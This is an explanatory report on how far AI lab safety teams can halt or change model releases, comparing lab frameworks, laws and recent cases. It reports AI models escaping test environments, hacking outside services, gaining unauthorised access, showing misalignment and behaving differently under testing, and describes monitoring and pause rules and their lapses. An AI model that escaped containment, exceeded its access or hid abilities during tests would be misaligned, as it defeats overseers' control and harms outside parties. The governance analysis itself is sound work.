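# How much authority should AI lab safety teams have to halt or change a model release?

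## What is being decided, and what counts as latitude?

AI labs are companies that build general-purpose AI models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text, produce computer code or carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. Some of the models' abilities are dangerous if misused, such as finding flaws in other people's software or explaining how to grow a pathogen. The labs therefore employ safety teams to test models for danger, build safeguards and monitor models in use. A lab's leadership consists of the chief executive and the people the chief executive appoints to make decisions, and a board of directors usually oversees them.

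Someone has to decide whether a model is ready for release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "deployment decision". It is often more than a yes or no, since a lab can release a model gradually, limit who gets it, or let people use it only on the lab's own computers.

Latitude is the range of decisions a person may make without first asking a superior. A researcher who may switch off a model and explain afterwards has far more latitude than one who may rerun a test but not delay a launch. How much latitude matters depends on when in a model's lifecycle the person can use it and whether anyone can undo the result.

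### From training to later updates

Developing a model starts with training, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides into two stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a vast number of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model through methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A lab can interrupt either stage and resume from a saved copy, so a halt during training is among the easiest to reverse, though it is still expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The stricter security standards behind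 these steps had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, then test again before and after release. Most large labs describe this process in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the lab tests for, what safeguards those dangers require and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve such frameworks. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. These are separate commitments, and some companies make only one of them. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions only for halting deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA set them only for halting development.

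Test results alone rarely settle the matter. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had only expert assessments and a few days of preliminary results. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and continued testing. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can stay hidden until after release, and more testing may not reveal it.

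The next step is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argued that the most advanced systems will be used inside the labs first, and that governance of this step appeared to be absent. There is now some governance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on a review process that comes before internal deployment. Outsiders still see little of this step. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that public scrutiny often pushes a company to fix the visible faults of a released model, but internal use attracts no such scrutiny. A lab can cut off its staff's access at any time, but it cannot undo what the model has already done, especially if someone has used that access to copy the model out of the company. A safety team whose authority begins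 at public release has no say over internal deployment.

A limited release opens the model to a chosen group. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with the model introduced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and planned general availability for later. The restriction was not entirely OpenAI's idea. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". During a limited release, the lab can still add or drop users, tighten a filter or delay the next group, and having fewer users limits how much can go wrong.

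General release removes that limit. It is also the last point at which a lab can stop without taking a model away from many customers. Anthropic stopped there in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

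O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, give two reasons why a model's dangers may not appear until after release. Tests before launch miss things, and the model may get stronger because users find better ways to build on it or because the lab ships small updates that nobody has assessed as carefully as the original. Their remedies range from blocking particular users to a full shutdown, with caps on the number of requests, filters on outputs and bans on high-stakes uses in between. They note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. They worry that companies will be more hesitant to pull models as that dependence grows.

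### Hosted models and published weights

All of those remedies assume that the lab still controls access to the model. It does if the model is hosted, meaning that the model runs on computers the lab controls and users send requests to it. At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that day that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown late that evening in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. So a lab can withdraw a hosted model from hundreds of millions of people within hours and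 restore it within weeks, with some disruption to everyone who had built on it.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Some labs publish them for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. Bengio and colleagues note that a website can delete its copy, which deters casual misusers, but determined ones will have saved their own. They add that the developer can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it, and that users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because most of its restrictions would be unenforceable. A lab can therefore reverse a mistaken decision to withhold weights, but not a mistaken decision to publish them. Theft of a hosted model's weights would have much the same effect as publishing them, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed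 public case as of December 2025.

Even when a developer hosts its model, some effects of a release can't be reversed. If the model has told a stranger how to design a new pathogen, shutting it down doesn't undo the disclosure. O'Brien and colleagues use this example to argue that some safeguards have to act automatically, before any human could intervene.

### The scale of powers

A safety team, or one of its members, could hold any of several powers over these steps. They run roughly from weakest to strongest.

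| Power | What its holder can do | What leadership can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To be heard | Put a finding before whoever decides | Go ahead regardless |
| To escalate | Pass the decision up to someone with more authority, if need be past a manager | Go ahead if that person agrees |
| To impose a hold | Stop the launch for a set time | Go ahead when the time runs out, or sooner if the rules allow an override |
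| To require changes | Make the launch depend on, say, a stricter filter or fewer users | Make the change, or not launch |
| To co-approve | Withhold one of two necessary signatures | Take the dispute to whoever the rules name to settle it |
| To veto | Refuse the launch | Try to persuade the holder, or ask the board to step in |

This order is rough because the details of a power can make it stronger or weaker. A three-day hold matters far more the day before launch than a month before. The right to require changes is weaker if leadership judges whether the changes are good enough. Co-approval is in effect a veto if nobody is named to break a tie. One person may also have different powers at different stages, such as the power to delay general release but only the right to be heard about training.

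In this report, a hold expires at a set time unless someone with more authority extends it. A veto is a refusal that leadership cannot override through an ordinary decision. Much of the disagreement about safety teams' authority comes from people arguing against a veto when the proposal was for a hold.

### Deciding, defaulting and overriding

People usually ask who decides on a release, and an organisation chart often shows this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an advisory group makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

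A chart of that kind doesn't show what happens if nobody decides. Unless a rule provides otherwise, the model goes out on its launch date even if the people concerned are still arguing. The default can also be to pause. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, a sign that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the sign is a false positive. Because nobody has to win an argument for the pause to happen, a junior employee on duty under a rule like that may have more practical power than a senior one who must persuade a committee before a deadline.

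An override is a decision by someone senior to proceed despite a hold or a recorded objection. Two labs might both let an evaluator stop a launch, but the evaluator has less power if their own manager can lift the stop with a short message than if only the chief executive can, in writing and with notice to the board. O'Brien and colleagues urge labs to write down who has authority over a deployed model, including who takes over when the top decision-makers are unreachable. They deliberately leave open how to divide that authority.

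### A launch in 36 hours

In a hypothetical case, a lab plans to launch a hosted model in 36 hours. Leadership has approved the launch, customers know the date, and earlier tests looked acceptable. During the final checks, an evaluator on the safety team finds a flaw in the filter that should block help with making a certain kind of toxin. When the user breaks the request into small, innocent-looking steps, the filter misses it in 7 of 40 attempts.

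The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. It comes from only forty attempts, and no specialist has checked whether the seven answers would help a poisoner or only repeat a textbook. The evaluator also doesn't know whether older models already on sale give the same answers, or whether monitoring after launch would catch someone working this way.

A safeguard that sometimes fails cannot by itself be a reason to stop a release, or no lab would ever release anything. Anthropic made this argument against the June order. The government's concern, as Anthropic understood it, rested on a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could do what the bypass revealed, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt essentially all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point holds. The decision should depend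 on how wide the gap in the safeguard is and how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, and the evaluator knows neither on the first evening.

The lab can make two kinds of error, and guarding against one makes the other more likely. If it waits and the flaw turns out to be trivial, the error is a false alarm. The lab loses sales, annoys customers, leaves staff idle and may fall behind a competitor. The public loses too, because some of the people waiting for the model would use it to do good, such as finding and repairing weak software. If the lab launches and the flaw is serious, the error is a miss, and people outside the lab may be hurt.

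Two reasonable people can agree on the probability that a flaw will be exploited and still disagree about whether to delay a launch. Let *D* be the loss from a delay long enough to check and repair the filter. Let *H* be the harm if someone exploits the flaw before the lab closes it, and *p* the probability that this happens if the launch goes ahead. Waiting is worth it when *p* × *H* is greater than *D*, or when *p* is greater than *D*/*H*. Suppose the evaluator and the chief executive agree that *p* is about 3 per cent. The evaluator thinks the harm would be 200 times as bad as the delay, so any probability above 0.5 per cent justifies waiting. The chief executive thinks it would be 10 times as bad, so the probability would have to exceed 10 per cent. The evaluator would therefore delay the launch and the chief executive would go ahead, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

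They have reasons for their different figures. The evaluator has read the seven answers and will remember them if something goes wrong, but has probably not seen the contracts that depend on the date. The chief executive has seen them, is responsible for the payroll, and may sincerely believe that a delay will let a less careful rival take the market. O'Brien and colleagues list that competitive pressure among the reasons companies may be slow to restrict their own models. The chief executive may also know of a second safeguard that the evaluator has never worked on. Most of *H* would fall on people outside the company, so neither of them would bear it in full, while *D* appears in the company's accounts within the quarter.

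Because the model is hosted, the lab could launch it, monitor it closely and withdraw it if the flaw proved serious, which lowers *H* as long as the monitoring works. If the weights were published, the lab could not withdraw the model, and the same 7 failures in 40 would matter far more. In either case, 36 hours is enough time to run the test a few hundred more times, but it may well be too short to find a toxicologist to read the answers and then repair the filter.

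## Who can halt or change a release today?

None of the published safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI lets a safety researcher block a release. Most leave the decision to the chief executive or other senior executives, who take advice from specialists. At Anthropic, a second person must also sign off. A committee of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI has the clearest power to stop a release against a chief executive's wishes, under terms OpenAI agreed with two state attorneys general in 2025.

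### OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still using the old framework in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level under that framework, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the classification when the model went on general release two days later. The rules on who decides are in an appendix to version 2, dated April 2025.

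OpenAI staff first run automated tests on every model the framework covers and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has reached a danger threshold, and it can ask for deeper testing first, such as trials with outside experts. A Safeguards Report then describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. After reading it, the group can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a different kind of release.

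The group's role in all of this is advisory. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership may also decide without the group. The appendix states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it cannot block a launch by withholding its opinion. On the scale of powers set out earlier, the group has the right to be heard.

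There is a reasonable case for the filibuster rule. Without it, a committee could stop a launch by failing to meet, which would give it an unintended veto and leave nobody having to defend the result. The rule also lets a chief executive pull a dangerous model at midnight without waiting for a quorum. But it makes the group's influence depend on leadership's willingness to listen.

Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so one appointee can settle what the group recommends. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. They also mean that a member who keeps advising against launches will, within a year, need the person who wanted to launch to renew their term.

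The group does make some decisions itself. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of severe harm might come about, and it makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a borderline model. The second power matters because a model outside the framework never goes through the process. OpenAI expects the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

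Under the framework, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model at its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. These rules appear to bind the chief executive too, and an evaluator could cite either one in an argument. But if the evaluator and the chief executive disagree about whether safeguards are sufficient, the chief executive's judgement prevails.

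The board can overrule leadership by reversing a decision or ordering a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports. But the appendix does not require leadership to wait for the committee before launching a model, so the board may not learn of a dispute until after the release.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer framework covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The newer framework also requires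 a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

It adds little about who decides. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code, and the Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. For more detail on deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

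Personnel changes may matter as much as either document. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role. A month later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. Neither report describes a change to the written decision rights. But the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to oversee the framework with the head of the safety organisation, and if Chen's report is right, that person is now also in charge of research.

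OpenAI described a stronger check in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. It said it had a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which approved either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold. Neither of OpenAI's current frameworks mentions the board.

### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its specialists assess the dangers and draft the report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must then both agree that the assessment is adequate and that development and deployment plans can go ahead.

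The policy doesn't name anyone to break a tie between them, so, read literally, it gives the officer a veto. The officer also reviews major contracts, checks whether the policy has enough resources, and makes judgement calls about what the policy means.

The veto's strength depends on who can dismiss the officer, but the policy does not specify who appoints or removes them. If the chief executive can replace the officer at will, a refusal lasts only as long as the chief executive tolerates it, but an officer whom only the board can remove can keep refusing. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. As a co-founder, he is harder to dismiss than an ordinary employee, but he is also a senior executive with a large stake in the company's success, and is far removed in the organization from the evaluator who found the flaw.

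A further gap arises because Risk Reports follow a schedule that isn't tied to launches. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy sets out approval steps for Risk Reports but not for these analyses. The officer does approve "relevant" deployment decisions and also interprets the policy, so the officer probably has a good deal of say over which launches need approval.

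The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust rank above the chief executive and the officer. The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of the board. Both bodies usually learn of a decision only after it has been made, and then receive the Risk Report and the internal criticism of it. Unlike OpenAI's appendix, the policy doesn't expressly let the board reverse the decision, though a board can always instruct or replace a chief executive.

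The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report in advance in one situation, when what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed. In this analysis, a lab concedes that AI systems like its own are dangerous but argues that its model adds little danger because other developers' models create much the same danger anyway.

That argument deserves suspicion because every lab in a race can make it about every other lab, and executives watching a rival's launch date will find it especially persuasive. Moving the decision to people further from the race is a sensible precaution. The policy's weakness is that it does not specify who determines whether the argument played a "major role". OpenAI also allows itself to relax safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must publicly acknowledge the change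 and stay more protective than that developer, but it needs no special approval from the board.

According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the Trust gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments can embarrass Anthropic and may change its mind about the next model, but the policy does not require Anthropic to delay a launch while it waits for them.

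### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four labs' 2025 frameworks gave much less detail. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came closest to giving a committee the power to decide. If a model reached one of the framework's danger thresholds, general release could go ahead only after a "corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The February 2025 version listed three councils as examples of such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a company co-founder. Such a council can withhold approval, while OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. But Google's framework did not say who chose the councils' members or who could overrule them.

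At Meta, research and product teams reviewed the remaining risk, with help from other specialists where needed. A leadership team then asked for more testing, required further safeguards or approved the release. Microsoft's staff sent their assessment and a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance, who made the final decision or delegated it. The framework did not specify how far down the company the decision could be delegated, so in principle it could be made at quite a low level.

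xAI planned to name a "risk owner" for each area of danger, such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over a model. These people were responsible for reducing the risk in their area. The framework also described a temporary shutdown of a system as something xAI might do in an emergency. It did not connect the two by giving a risk owner the authority to order the shutdown.

| Lab | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What front-line staff may do alone |
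| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board; the foundation's safety committee can halt a release | Raise concerns; if paged, pause model activity after a top-priority alert |
| Anthropic | Specialists who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | No express power in the policy | Criticise the Risk Report; report suspected breaches |
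| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Not specified | Report concerns, anonymously if they wish |
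| xAI (2025) | Risk owners are responsible for reducing risk | Not specified | Not specified | Raise concerns with government agencies |

### What the evaluator could do

Suppose the evaluator with the leaky toxin filter, 36 hours from launch, works at OpenAI. The framework has a fast track for urgent reports to the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair should then coordinate an immediate response with leadership. OpenAI intends it for rare cases when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, and "severe" has the high threshold given above. Seven suspicious answers that no toxicologist has read may not qualify. If they do, the group gets the evaluator's report quickly, but the chief executive still makes the decision.

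The same evaluator, if paged under the 30-minute rule of August 2026, might have more power over a training run than over the launch. OpenAI says the underlying monitoring covers all tool use by Astra, as well as reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as one called Sol use tools. The rule is the closest to a front-line hold in either company's published documents. It applies to what a model is doing at that moment, so it would not let anyone postpone a launch because a filter misses material it should block. OpenAI has not specified who may restart the activity after a pause.

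At Anthropic, the evaluator could take the finding to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who can refuse to sign. The evaluator might also have known more beforehand, because Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July 2026, all of those staff received the complete version, but Anthropic restricted access because some of the material was too sensitive to share that widely as the company grew. At OpenAI, employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information.

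Written criticism of Anthropic's Risk Report also goes beyond the evaluator's manager. The chief executive and the officer receive it with the report, followed by the board and the Trust. Directors therefore see objections that leadership rejected, though normally after the decision. Staff can separately report a suspected breach of the policy to the officer or to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and since February 2026 they have been able to make an informal inquiry first. Reporting may not help before the launch, however, because a filter that fails in 7 of 40 attempts does not necessarily breach the policy.

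### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how internal governance ensures that this happens. The Act lets each company choose who makes these decisions, so a lab whose framework assigns them all to the chief executive complies with that part of the law if the chief executive makes them.

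New York's legislature tried to go further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An evaluator worried about a release could have cited that prohibition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to that of California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

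European rules come closest to regulating how AI companies organise themselves internally. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that the risk management works. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

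Under the Code, the member of management responsible for supporting and monitoring risk work may not also run the core business that creates the risk, such as research or product development. If an executive at OpenAI now runs both research and safety, as Chen reported, OpenAI would have to give the monitoring role to someone else. The Code also commits signatories not to proceed with a model whose risks they have judged unacceptable, but it leaves that judgement to the company and gives no individual a veto.

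The Code's requirements could become stricter without an amendment. METR (2025) notes in an annotated sample framework that signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". If several labs gave their safety teams the power to impose a hold and it worked well, a regulator could argue that signatories without such a power no longer met that standard.

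Regulators can also stop a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The US government showed in June that it could force a withdrawal within hours. Neither power is much help to an evaluator on the evening before a launch, unless they are willing to take their concerns outside the company.

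### The attorneys general and OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2025 it planned to restructure its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, not to oppose the plan. That October they agreed not to object, on conditions that changed who can stop a release.

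The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. The Safety and Security Committee became a committee of the foundation. According to terms published by Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, the committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even when the model falls within the risk thresholds that would otherwise permit release. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board and can observe the company's board meetings, but may not be a member of the company's board. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

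This is a veto, and it is wider than the power in the Preparedness Framework of six months earlier, which had the committee review decisions and let the board reverse them. The committee need not show that anyone broke a rule or misread a threshold. It could stop the launch solely because its members were worried about the toxin filter.

OpenAI's board committee can stop a launch, but a launch doesn't need its approval, so the model goes out if its members do nothing. To step in, they would first have to hear about a problem, and they are directors with other jobs who depend largely on management for information about a model. An evaluator who finds a flaw a day and a half before launch has no published right to call the committee directly. In practice, the committee's veto, the strongest at OpenAI, may therefore depend on whether leadership, or the advisory group that leadership appoints,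 passes on bad news in time.

### Binding powers and advice

The foundation committee's power to halt a release is binding, and OpenAI cannot remove it by editing a company policy, because it committed to the terms with two public officials. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and the comments of Anthropic's outside reviewers are advisory. Anthropic's requirement for a second signature binds the chief executive while the policy stands, but the policy is voluntary.

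How firmly a voluntary rule binds a lab depends partly on how easily the lab can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. A chief executive who wanted to abolish the second signature would therefore need the board's consent. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides, as it does on launches. OpenAI's chief executive can therefore rewrite the rules that limit their own authority, though the board can reverse the changes.

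California's SB 53 requires a lab to follow its own framework, but OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their main rules on who decides in a different document from the one they use to comply with the law. OpenAI's official framework under the Act is the Frontier Governance Framework, which only refers to the appendix that contains the decision rights. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks.

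OpenAI's chief executive has written authority to launch a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice, whereas Anthropic's chief executive would break company policy by launching one without the officer's required approval. Whether that launch also broke the duty to follow a published framework would depend on what Anthropic had promised in its compliance documents. SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so California might have a separate case against a lab that advertised a second approval but ignored it.

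## What happened when these powers were tested?

In 2023, OpenAI set a rule for models that reach its Critical threshold, but it classified no model as Critical for almost three years. Astra became the first test of the rule, and of who would apply it, in the summer of 2026.

### Astra and the rule for Critical models

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that in July some OpenAI models other than Astra had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, along with four services that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon allowed code to run again under tighter restrictions, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to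 decide what could resume. It also paused some reinforcement learning, including part of Astra's, for two weeks.

Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI concluded separately, on the evening of 6 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and announced this the next day. It also voluntarily told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

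Under the framework, the decision to pause belonged to leadership, but OpenAI did not name the person who ordered it in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed reporters. Altman defended the pause on X, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety work, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended the pause, a researcher may have pressed for it, or Altman may have decided on his own. If it began with a researcher's objection, then being heard is sometimes enough to bring about a pause. If it began with Altman, the case is no evidence about what happens when a safety team and a chief executive disagree.

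On 28 August, three weeks after the finding, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On 1 September, it said it had judged that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. General release followed two days later, four weeks after the first warning.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework allowed further development of a model only if it scored "high" or below after taking safeguards into account. Under the 2025 version, which applied to Astra, OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risks during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

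OpenAI's action was narrower than a full halt, because some of Astra's training and testing met the new security requirements and continued. As of 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move "a significant number" of other jobs to more secure systems, and was moving its safety and alignment work first.

Whether this broke the rule depends on when the rule began to apply. On 7 August OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. By the time it classed Astra as Critical, on 1 September, it had already specified and tested the safeguards. On a literal reading, the duty to halt never arose, because OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards before it made that finding. On a stricter reading, a company that cannot rule out a danger should act as if the danger exists, so all work on Astra should have stopped on 7 August. The text supports either reading. Whoever decides when a model has crossed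 the threshold therefore also decides whether development has to stop, and at OpenAI leadership makes the final decision.

It's also hard to say how much the rule influenced the pause. OpenAI dates the two weeks from the Hugging Face incident, before it had any finding about Astra to act on. Yet the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. Altman gave the journalist Alex Heath another reason, which was that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes acted against the goals their developers intended. The Critical threshold for cyberattacks is based on what a model can do, and a badly behaved model can fall well short of it. Leadership seems to have done more than its own rule required in some respects, but less than a full halt in others. This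 is decent evidence that executives will sometimes stop expensive work without a rule forcing them to, but much weaker evidence that the rule would restrain an executive who wanted to continue.

The decision to release Astra is harder to assess. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol, the earlier model. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, though other safeguards were also in place. The company also gave both models very hard tasks to test whether they would try to break into surrounding systems. Sol tried in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. The framework does not define "sufficient" as a percentage, so somebody had to decide what met that standard, and OpenAI presented the decision as its own belief.

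OpenAI also changed the release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity abilities first and other defenders would get them later. An evaluator with the power to require changes might have imposed this kind of condition, but here the company imposed it on itself.

Anthropic assessed its own risks that month and, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, said it would not need one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's means of controlling it, but dropped that promise in February 2026. It argued in its policy that the world could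 end up "less safe" if one developer paused while others with weak safeguards carried on.

The argument has some force, since a pause at one lab does not slow a careless rival, but every lab in a race can use it, as with marginal risk analysis. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, was more hopeful and thought OpenAI's pause could guide later cases. She argued that what matters is whether a lab gives itself "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard, however long that takes.

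Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, the researchers had some influence over the decision that no safety framework gives them. Forlini called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. A month earlier, though, OpenAI had described a halt to internal deployment, in which it suspended internal access to a model built for very long tasks and then restored part of that access.

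### Decisions that take minutes

Leadership had weeks to think about Astra. OpenAI's 30-minute rule of August 2026 covers a more urgent case, in which a model in training starts doing something dangerous on a live network and a meeting the next morning would be too late. The teams that receive the alert, who are much lower in the company, decide whether to pause, and the published rule does not require them to ask an executive first.

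Under the rule, worrying activity could run for an hour, longer than the rule's name suggests, even if everyone does what OpenAI expects. The company aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes.

The arrangement was tested within five weeks. On 20 September, an internal research model made contact with the outside from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an alert went out within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

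Those times add up to at most 2 hours and 48 minutes from the first sign of trouble to the halt. If this was a top-priority alert, the 30-minute rule required a stop within about 45 minutes of that sign, so the halt came about two hours late.

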